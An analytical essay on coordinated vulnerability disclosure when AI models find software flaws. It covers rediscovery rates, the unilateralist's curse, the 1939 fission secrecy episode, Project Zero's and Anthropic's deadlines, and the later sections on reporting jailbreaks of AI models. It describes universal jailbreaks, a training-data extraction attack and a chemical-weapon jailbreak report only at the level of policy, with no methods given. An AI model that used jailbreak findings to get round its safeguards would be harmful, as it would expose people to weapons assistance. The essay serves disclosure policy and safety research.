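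*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates in a set of more than 2,600 flaws, counting a flaw as rediscovered only if two different parties had reported it. The overall rate was 12.7%, and rates ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system. For those two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so an average spread evenly over a year would understate the risk during a short embargo. The RAND figure may be lower partly because people who keep flaws private prefer ones that are hard to find.

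Maintainers report much more duplication among flaws found with AI. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel, wrote in an April email discussion that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix (Greg KH, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat had also seen duplicates arrive during embargoes. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were reported by more than one person. These are impressions from people who handle the reports, and nobody seems to have measured the rate systematically to compare it with the older ones.

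An experiment suggests why duplicates are so common. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran each of several AI models twice on the same test. GLM-5.3 found 127 confirmed flaws in the first run and 115 in the second, including 82 (65%) of those from the first. Across the models, 35% to 83% of the flaws found in either run were found in both. Two strangers using different models and instructions would presumably find fewer of the same flaws. But many people use the same few models, and even a much smaller overlap would exceed the rates of 2017.

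These figures cover people who report flaws, but q concerns attackers, who don't report what they find. Three parties reported the PHP flaw of October 2026 within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. Still, judging by VulnCheck's 1.3% figure, few of the flaws that honest researchers find with AI seem to end up in known attacks.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery in the Chromium and Firefox browsers to measure how hard flaws are to find, and concluded that finding and patching them makes attackers' work harder. An old objection to looking for flaws at all is that a patch mainly draws attackers' attention to a weakness they would have missed. That would be right if q, the chance of rediscovery, were close to zero.

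### When several teams hold the same result

Frequent rediscovery also means that several teams often have to decide whether to publish the same finding. Suppose publication would do more harm than good, and each of n teams has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one team publishes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one team, 41% for five and 65% for ten.

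When anyone can publish, the most optimistic team decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when no one is selfish or careless. The paper compares it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

The desire for priority probably makes the problem worse, because a team that stands to gain credit may more easily persuade itself that publication is safe. If that raised each team's chance of error from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five teams would publish would rise from 41% to 67%.

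A majority vote largely removes the problem. At least three of the five teams would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

This assumes the teams' errors are independent. If all five teams rely on the same risk assessment, they will all be wrong whenever it is, and the vote will fail 10% of the time, as often as a single team would. Researchers who trained in the same places and consult the same AI models probably make partly correlated errors.

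The teams must also know about one another, and teams with a dangerous result have reason to keep it quiet. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest methods that a team can use alone. It can imagine the vote and publish only if it believes most of the others would vote to publish. Or it can assume that it is the most optimistic of the group and ask whether it would still go ahead. In one version of their model, two agents should each act only if they estimate a benefit of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four agents the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. Teams can also defer to an existing institution, such as a law or a journal's screening procedure. Teams that can talk safely can compare their reasons.

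A rule that lets any one team block publication creates the opposite problem. Suppose publication would do good and each of five teams has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. If all five must agree, the chance that they suppress a useful warning is again 41%. With a majority vote, it is less than 1%. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. They also question whether only those able to act should vote, since many other people bear the consequences.

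Bostrom and colleagues' most serious doubt is that much historical progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a little recklessness helped. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so they may need less encouragement to act alone.

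Ellsberg's case is also a poor guide to publishing hazardous methods, because his leak embarrassed a government but did not give anyone a new means of attack.

### The attempt to keep fission secret in 1939

The best-documented attempt to get rival teams to withhold findings failed, partly because scientists wanted to publish first. In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, learned that scientists had split the uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard urged him to keep the research quiet.

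On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He raised the idea of withholding results and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

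The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and submitted their own papers on 16 March, a day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to accept a majority decision, and the journal delayed printing. At the end of the month Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to ask the French to do the same. They proposed that authors keep sending papers to journals to establish priority, while editors delayed printing them. Leading British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

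Joliot refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, says this was apparently because a related letter was already in print. Weart, who drew on the French group's papers and recollections, found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia.

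If the French stayed silent while others published, they would lose the credit, and with it perhaps the money to develop nuclear power. An American press release had already described their March discovery as confirmation of work in Washington. The Washington group had actually observed a different and much less important release of neutrons, but the press release suggested to the French that the secret was getting out and that others were getting the credit.

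On 22 April *Nature* published the French group's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

Distrust and rivalry contributed to this failure at least as much as misjudgement, which is the only cause in the simplest version of the unilateralist's curse. The distrust and rivalry might have been weaker if the request had come earlier and from someone better known. Weart thinks the French would have taken the plan more seriously from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. Szilard came to see that withholding results is harder on some people than others, and he later suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before they had made a name for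 themselves.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, when war made scientists more willing to accept it and a committee of physicists began screening American papers. Columbia had already persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Everyone in the field knew the general idea of a chain reaction by then, but withholding this one measurement may still have delayed Germany by years.

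### The arguments for openness and for restraint

People who favour openness usually begin by saying that attackers will get the knowledge anyway. Rowan Zellers, who helped build the fake-news model Grover, argued in 2019 that malicious groups could easily make their own, that defenders needed one to study, and that obscurity does not provide security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, accepted that language models could be dangerous, but thought this was a reason to release them, so that researchers could expose and prevent misuse.

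Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, made the argument more forcefully in 2026. He called flaws found by AI "pretty much by definition not secret" and considered it a waste of time to handle them on a private list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. People who report to such a list can't see each other's reports, so maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates.

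Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. It also gives a reason for openness that doesn't depend on what attackers know. A small private group is less likely to find the best fix, since it has fewer people to test the fix and may overlook legitimate uses of the code. Openness can therefore raise f in the model. Even so, the documentation tells reporters not to post a reproducer (the code or input that triggers the bug) but to offer it to maintainers privately.

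The first reason for restraint is that publication can't be undone. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative in 1939. Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

Shevlane and Dafoe add that telling people about a danger does not empower them if they have no good way to respond. For example, someone who learns that any voice on the phone may be fake has a new worry and may start to distrust genuine calls.

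In a message to the 2026 email discussion, quoted by Bachmeyer (2026), a firm called ROI AI said developers could reasonably work on a fix in public if they left out sensitive details, but that publishing the vulnerability report itself was "careless". Bachmeyer replied that other users of AI were likely to find the same flaws, which makes the report less secret than it seems.

Bagnall accepted that duplicates were common, but he argued that AI also makes it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack. It therefore becomes more important for everyone to install the fix at the same time, at least where the likely attackers are opportunists with little skill. He doubted that one policy would suit every project. Some engineers at his company seemed to plan upgrades to OpenStack, a cloud computing system, full-time, while curl updated automatically on their workstations.

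## Reporting a flaw before publishing it

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the standard procedure in computer security for warning people privately about a flaw before publishing it. The procedure also determines when the finder gets credit.

### From discovery to credit

The finder first confirms that the flaw is real and describes it in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The finder then sends the report to the vendor or open-source project responsible for the code, and preferably to nobody else. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations. Project Zero (2019) explains that wider sharing has led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

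The maintainers acknowledge the report and check it. If they don't reply, the finder can ask an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC to reach them. If they reply that the flaw is harmless or that they won't fix it, Project Zero publishes the details as an ordinary bug, with its own assessment of the response. Project Zero noticed that vendors assessed its reports much more carefully once they understood that dismissing a report wouldn't keep it secret.

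The maintainers then write a patch. It is worth having the finder help test it, because some first patches have been incomplete or have introduced a new flaw. The maintainers release the finished patch, usually with a security advisory that describes the flaw and names the finder. The finder publishes the technical details at the same time or later.

Finders don't always get this credit, because some maintainers release a fix without an advisory. Google has made credit more certain for flaws in its own products. According to its *Expanding Transparency*, Google automatically publishes any report submitted since 1 December 2026 that earns at least $10,000 from its main bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It waits at least 30 days after the fix, and finders can propose edits or remain anonymous.

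Since 11 September 2026, European law has also required manufacturers selling in the EU to tell the authorities within 24 hours about any flaw that attackers are exploiting, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

### Why the procedure needs a deadline

For more than a decade, the researchers who later worked at Project Zero let vendors decide when a flaw became public. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. A vendor that believed only it and the finder knew about a flaw had little reason to hurry. The finder had promised to wait for the fix, so they could not warn users or claim credit in the meantime. Google (2010) still saw no consensus on whether waiting for the fix or publishing immediately was safer for users.

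Project Zero's policy was to give every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and then publish it, with or without a patch. The vendor gets time to work before the flaw is made public, and the deadline gives it a reason to assign engineers to the problem. The finder may have to wait for credit, but the vendor can't delay or block publication. Users have some assurance that a flaw they don't know about won't stay open indefinitely.

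Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85%) within Project Zero's 90-day deadline and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero chose those two examples, and vendors may have been getting faster for other reasons, but the contrast with the earlier years of unanswered reports is large.

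A deadline also has to be believable. By its own count, Project Zero had extended only 10 of its 2,103 deadlines. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in processor chips.

Deadlines can distort priorities, however. Some vendors fixed the flaws Project Zero reported before flaws that had no deadline, regardless of which were more serious. Project Zero's solution is for every researcher to set a deadline, which would make vendors choose by severity again. That seems right for a vendor with spare engineers, but a volunteer project with fifty deadlines in the same month would still have to miss some.

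### Project Zero's new rules

In 2021 Project Zero added an incentive to patch early. Under its "90+30" rule (Willis, 2021), if a vendor patched a flaw within the 90-day deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users could install it. If the vendor patched on day 47, for example, Project Zero published on day 77.

Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. Under the rules Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure*, it publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The grace period has also ended. Project Zero will still publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, someone else has revealed it, or the vendor asks. It will also still grant rare extensions for cases like Spectre.

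Silvanovich gives three reasons. Attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. They can also use AI to work backwards from a patch to an attack so quickly that the extra 30 days may only create "a false sense of secrecy". And Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

Vendors will have to work much faster to meet the 30-day rule. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its reports, includes 46 from January to early August 2026 whose 90-day deadlines had passed by 3 November. Vendors had closed 37 of them (80%) within 90 days, but only 21 (46%) within 60 days and 15 (33%) within 30. If the 30-day rule had applied and vendors had worked at the same speed, two-thirds of these flaws would have become public while still open.

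Vendors knew they had 90 days, so some could probably have moved faster. FreeType, an open-source font library, closed all four of its reports within four days. The graphics-chip designer Imagination took 84 to 101 days. Of the six reports still overdue on 3 November, five were about Google's own Android software and Pixel phones.

Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw hardly helped attackers, because turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skill and anyone with that skill could find other flaws. AI has weakened this argument for the same reason it has weakened the case for waiting after a patch. The shorter deadlines will therefore protect users only if vendors speed up their fixes enough that few flaws are published unfixed.

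Silvanovich accepts that an immediate cut could have harmed users. Vendors also told Project Zero that some might give up on a deadline they had no hope of meeting, so the cuts come in stages. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will "burn out and give up", as quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

### Announcing a report without describing the flaw

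Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced most of the flaws it finds within about a week of reporting them, long before it explains them. It names the vendor and product and gives the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) introduced this policy to help companies that build products from other companies' parts. For instance, a chip maker may fix a flaw in its driver while phone makers that use the driver don't know there is a fix to install.

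Willis expected the announcements to give attackers no material help, because complex software always contains flaws and the entries include no technical details. This argument is convincing for an isolated entry, but on 3 November 2026 the list included 25 open flaws in Apple's image codecs, the code that reads and writes picture files. An attacker with an AI model and a limited budget could reasonably conclude that the codecs were a good place to search, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard.

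The same entries give Project Zero a partial claim to priority. They show that it had reported a flaw in a particular product by a particular date, and readers can later match each entry to the full report by its reference number. Until the full report comes out, if a rival publishes a flaw in the same product, outsiders can't tell whether it is the one Project Zero found. They also have to trust Google's records. A student who posted a similar notice on a personal website might not be trusted as much, although a hash commitment, which Anthropic publishes for each of its findings, can supply some of the missing proof.

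An early announcement works best for products that people already expect to have flaws. When the NSA announced weaknesses in deployed cryptography without naming the algorithms, experts immediately began guessing which ones were affected, because there were few candidates and a flaw in any of them would have been important.

### Anthropic's rules for flaws its models find

Three days after Project Zero's change, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines of its own in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The new deadlines cover flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software and apply to reports made from 1 January 2027. Earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline.

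Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers will have 30 days to fix a flaw of critical or high severity and 45 days to fix any other. If they don't respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to take the report to an outside coordinator, without extending the original deadline. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will usually wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. Until now it has waited 30 days before escalating a report and 45 days after a patch before publishing details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

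| | Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deadline | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest |
| Extension | Only in rare cases | 14 days on request if the maintainer is making progress |
| Full details after an early patch | On the original deadline | Usually 30 days after the patch |
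| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days, under Google's general policy | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

The two organisations disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argues that every flaw should have the same deadline, because severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Silvanovich is right about the likelihood of discovery, but maintainers who can't fix everything in time still have to prioritise, and Anthropic's longer deadline for minor flaws lets them fix serious ones first.

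They also disagree about whether to wait after a patch before publishing. Silvanovich treats the time from patch to attack as zero, while admitting that this model is imperfect. Nobody seems to have measured the interval across many recent flaws. Himanshu Anand's 30-minute attack on React shows what one skilled person can do, and in November Google's threat analysts reported finding an attacker's server with a tool for researching flaws and turning them into attacks. But the public records of exploited flaws show no speeding up since 2022. Anthropic's 30-day wait probably does little against attackers who can analyse a patch with AI. It may still slow those who would only copy a published method, but it also withholds details that defenders could use to detect attacks.

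Anthropic has been less strict about its deadlines than Project Zero has. About three weeks after Anthropic launched its public dashboard of findings, VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without appearing on it, and that another 168 would reach the limit within a month. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that were already overdue. Publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws at once would have been dangerous, so the leniency is understandable, but maintainers may now expect more of it.

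### More reports than people can handle

The dashboard shows how far discovery has outrun repair. These are Anthropic's totals for open-source software from November 2025 to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws identified by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
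| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. The firms had examined only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic was still holding back many confirmed ones because it lacked the capacity to report them. To save time, it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' independent check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unfiltered findings.

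Faster review alone would not solve the problem, since maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws they knew about. The final share will be higher, because some of the reports were recent and Anthropic may not know of every patch. Still, more than 1,400 reports had no acknowledgement. Some of the work was also unnecessary. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that several totals fell in November because many reports turned out to duplicate the company's earlier ones.

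Open-source projects receive reports from many other sources. Partners with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. To reduce the load on projects, Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can and tries to agree on a pace with them before sending a large batch. In June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the Linux Foundation in launching Akrites, a shared team that handles security reports for critical open-source projects.

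Overloaded maintainers have begun to ask whether embargoes are worth the trouble. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, started a discussion about this on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Stanley was tempted to stop handling flaws found by AI models in secret, on the assumption that anyone else could find them too. Stanley also worried that maintainers who paste details of an embargoed flaw into a chatbot may be leaking it, because the chatbot's operator might train a later model on the conversation.

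Greg Dahlman replied that leaks through training shouldn't be the main concern, because the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days and training a large model takes much longer. He also thought that the cost of finding the flaw mattered, since a flaw found with a small, freely available model on a desktop computer is effectively public, while one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing may stay private for longer. He argued that dropping the embargo wouldn't produce a fix any sooner, because each public alarm interrupts maintainers who are already behind.

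The kernel developers' rule that AI-found bugs count as public follows Stanley's reasoning. Google's bug bounty now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, which also gives him some support. But duplicates rise when people send more reports of every kind, so that figure doesn't measure the chance that someone else will find a particular flaw. Dahlman's test is more useful to a researcher deciding how long to wait, although its answer can change within months, as it did when GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview.

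### HAWK, a disclosure that went smoothly

Private reporting worked well in the summer of 2026 for a flaw in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers had entered it in a competition that the US standards agency NIST opened in 2022 to find more signature methods that could withstand quantum computers. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and was in the third.

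Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found and checked a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) estimates that the attack cut the work needed to recover a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break.

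In June, Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers. It also consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the paper with working code, and the notice went to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The next day, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on the blog Cryptography Engineering that NIST was now very unlikely to make HAWK a standard. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its strength but remove most of the efficiency that made it attractive.

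Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so publication could not expose users and there was no patch to install. The people who most needed to know were easy to identify, and NIST runs its competition so that others will attack the candidates. Anyone could confirm the result by running the code on a small version of HAWK the designers had provided as a challenge.

The wait put little credit at risk because it lasted only four to just over eight weeks, depending on when in June Anthropic wrote to the designers. If rivals published the same result on average once every ten months, the chance of losing priority in that time would be at most about 17%. Green noted that the attack combined well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics, so the true rate of rival publication may have been higher.

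On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling and is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. It is far from practical, because the victim would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Nothing needed fixing before publication, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the result was right, because nobody can run the attack to test it. The delay reduced the risk of a false alarm about such a widely used cipher.

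In July, Anthropic wrote that researchers should consider what to do if a model broke cryptography that people were already using. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both found such weaknesses, and almost none of the conditions that had made the HAWK flaw easy to disclose still held. The affected systems were in use across the internet, their millions of operators could not all be warned privately, and replacing the cryptography would take years. Jailbreaks are difficult to disclose for a different reason. The finder knows exactly which company to tell, but the company may have no complete fix.

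## Why flaws in AI models fit this system badly

A disclosure deadline works best when one vendor can remove the flaw with a patch and users then replace the faulty version. It also helps if the flaw is about as dangerous at the deadline as when the finder reported it. Jailbreaks and other flaws in AI models often meet none of these conditions.

### How a model flaw differs from a software bug

Programmers can usually fix a software bug by correcting the code, but a model's behaviour comes mostly from its training. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that fixing a flaw may mean retraining the model, changing its design or redefining its purpose. It is also harder to tell whether a fix has worked, because the same request can produce different answers. A jailbreak that succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts might still succeed in three of 100 after the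 fix.

Researchers disagree about how completely flaws in AI models can be fixed. An earlier version of the same paper, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), suggests that some flaws affect every model of a given type and may have no solution with current technology. But in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has tested many leading models for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers.

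However, research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. A company could fix every jailbreak that outsiders report and still have weak safeguards. Ninety days may be more than it needs to block the reported method but much less than it needs to correct the underlying weakness. The finder then has to decide whether blocking the method counts as a fix.

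In 2023 researchers at Google found a way to make ChatGPT reveal private training data. They told OpenAI privately, waited the standard 90 days and published their paper in November, as Cattell and colleagues recount. The deadline gave OpenAI time to respond and gave the researchers a date when they could claim credit. It was easy to apply because only OpenAI had to act, and the company ran the model on its own servers. But Cattell and colleagues class this as a flaw that developers correct by changing the training data or method. Blocking the published attack would not necessarily remove what the model had memorised.

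Waiting also carries a risk for a researcher who finds a flaw in a hosted model. Users often can't see which version they are using, and nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw once the company has changed the model. After waiting 90 days, the researcher may be unable to show that the flaw existed. With most software, a sceptic can install the old version and check.

The same flaw often affects several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. The finder therefore has to contact each company, which can mean reporting to a dozen organisations and spending a day or more filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

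When a flaw affects several companies' models, publishing once the first company has a fix exposes the other companies' customers, while waiting for every company delays the finder's credit until the slowest one finishes. Software vendors met Project Zero's 90-day deadline 85% of the time. If each AI company had the same chance of finishing within 90 days, and those chances were independent, the probability that all of them would finish in time would be 44% for five companies (0.85⁵) and 14% for twelve.

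Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can correct a flaw only in the next version. Anyone who has the old weights can keep them, and an attacker has good reason to. A disclosure deadline is meant to give the developer time to make a repair, but the developer can't repair those copies.

The danger of a jailbreak depends on what the model can do and on what other tools can already do. A jailbreak that produces only facts anyone could find with a search engine on one model might produce expert help on its successor. A draft severity scale from Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

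A 90-day deadline does not adjust for such changes. If the developer releases a much more capable model with the same weakness on day 80, publishing on day 90 is far more dangerous than the finder expected. If a rival has meanwhile released an equally capable model without safeguards, waiting protects hardly anyone.

### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. These are the main programmes:

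| Programme | Who can take part | Can the finder publish? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Applicants it accepts | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Applicants it accepts | Participants sign a confidentiality agreement | $50,000, or less for partial success |
| Anthropic, hacking-related jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing the timing | None |

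The two biological programmes have similar terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that covers "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put every prompt, answer, finding and communication under an NDA. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made that programme permanent, doubled the reward and kept the NDA.

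Other bug bounties mostly exclude jailbreaks. Google (2023) ruled them out when it first set its criteria for AI flaws, and pointed people to a separate channel for reporting content. SecurityWeek reported that Google kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI bounty, arguing that a reward programme was not the right format for content problems. Google has also said that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", a claim that Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. Jailbreak reports also seem hard to judge. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes Google's plan to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly so that the company could learn to assess them objectively.

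Google's reasons may justify not paying for each jailbreak, but they don't explain why it has no private channel suited to serious ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two reporting options inside Google's products. A thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content sent no acknowledgement and gave them no way to follow up. A form for reporting illegal content carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak worked.

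OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which is separate from its biological programme, also excludes jailbreaks. The company's examples are jailbreaks that produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. The second condition favours flaws that resemble software bugs, so a dangerous jailbreak with no clear fix might not qualify.

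Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has no safe way to report a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons. This is slightly too strong, because the rules of Anthropic's public security bounty, dated May 2026, exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. In the same rules, Anthropic promises legal protection and an acknowledgement within three business days to people who report ordinary security flaws. It is unclear whether either promise covers a jailbreak sent to that address.

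An email address for safety reports doesn't guarantee a substantive reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI), which excludes model flaws from its bounty. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon. By August 2026 Barton-Cooper had received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's account, and the company may have fixed the flaw without replying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports for fear of creating evidence for a negligence lawsuit. Legal scholars raised this possibility in 2024, but nothing confirms that it explains why xAI didn't reply further.

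Under a 90-day deadline, Barton-Cooper could have published in January 2026. But a responsible researcher won't publish a working method for getting a model to help with chemical weapons, so the company could have ignored the deadline at little risk. Barton-Cooper eventually revealed that the jailbreak existed and that the company hadn't replied, but kept the method private. This puts some pressure on the company without helping attackers much.

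### What confidentiality does to credit

Participants in Anthropic's biological programme may say they took part but need consent to say what they found, so a student could not list the discovery on a résumé without it. The same terms allow Anthropic to publish the data participants submit. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person with a fully successful jailbreak of GPT-5.5, so participants were competing for priority, but only OpenAI could see who was ahead.

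Anthropic and OpenAI also decide what counts as success. Anthropic uses an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI awards smaller prizes at its own discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have a motive to understate severity, because a serious jailbreak embarrasses them. Gleave's organisation knows people at many of the companies, but even those companies dispute its severity ratings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

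A finder whose report is rejected may have no other way to get credit. HackerOne, the platform that runs Anthropic's programmes, lets companies disable disclosure. If a company does so, HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* forbids finders to publish any report without permission, including one the company has dismissed or marked as a duplicate. Project Zero, by contrast, publishes the reports vendors dismiss.

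There are good reasons to keep some details of a jailbreak secret after a fix. The company may have blocked only part of the jailbreak, and the rest may still work on a competitor's model. The harmful answers it produced also remain dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA should cover harmful outputs and full prompts. They object to a permanent ban on describing the work even in general terms, and to the lack of clear permission to warn governments and other affected companies. Their position seems reasonable, because a general description of a fixed jailbreak would give attackers little help and would still let the finder claim the discovery.

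Some researchers refuse to sign. Others post their jailbreaks on the social network X, which gets them credit immediately but leaves the company no time to respond.

Anthropic treats ordinary security flaws differently. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it supports researchers' right to publish, asks them to coordinate the timing and promises never to stop them reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Its newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks has similar rules. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without an NDA, publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic and report the same method to other companies.

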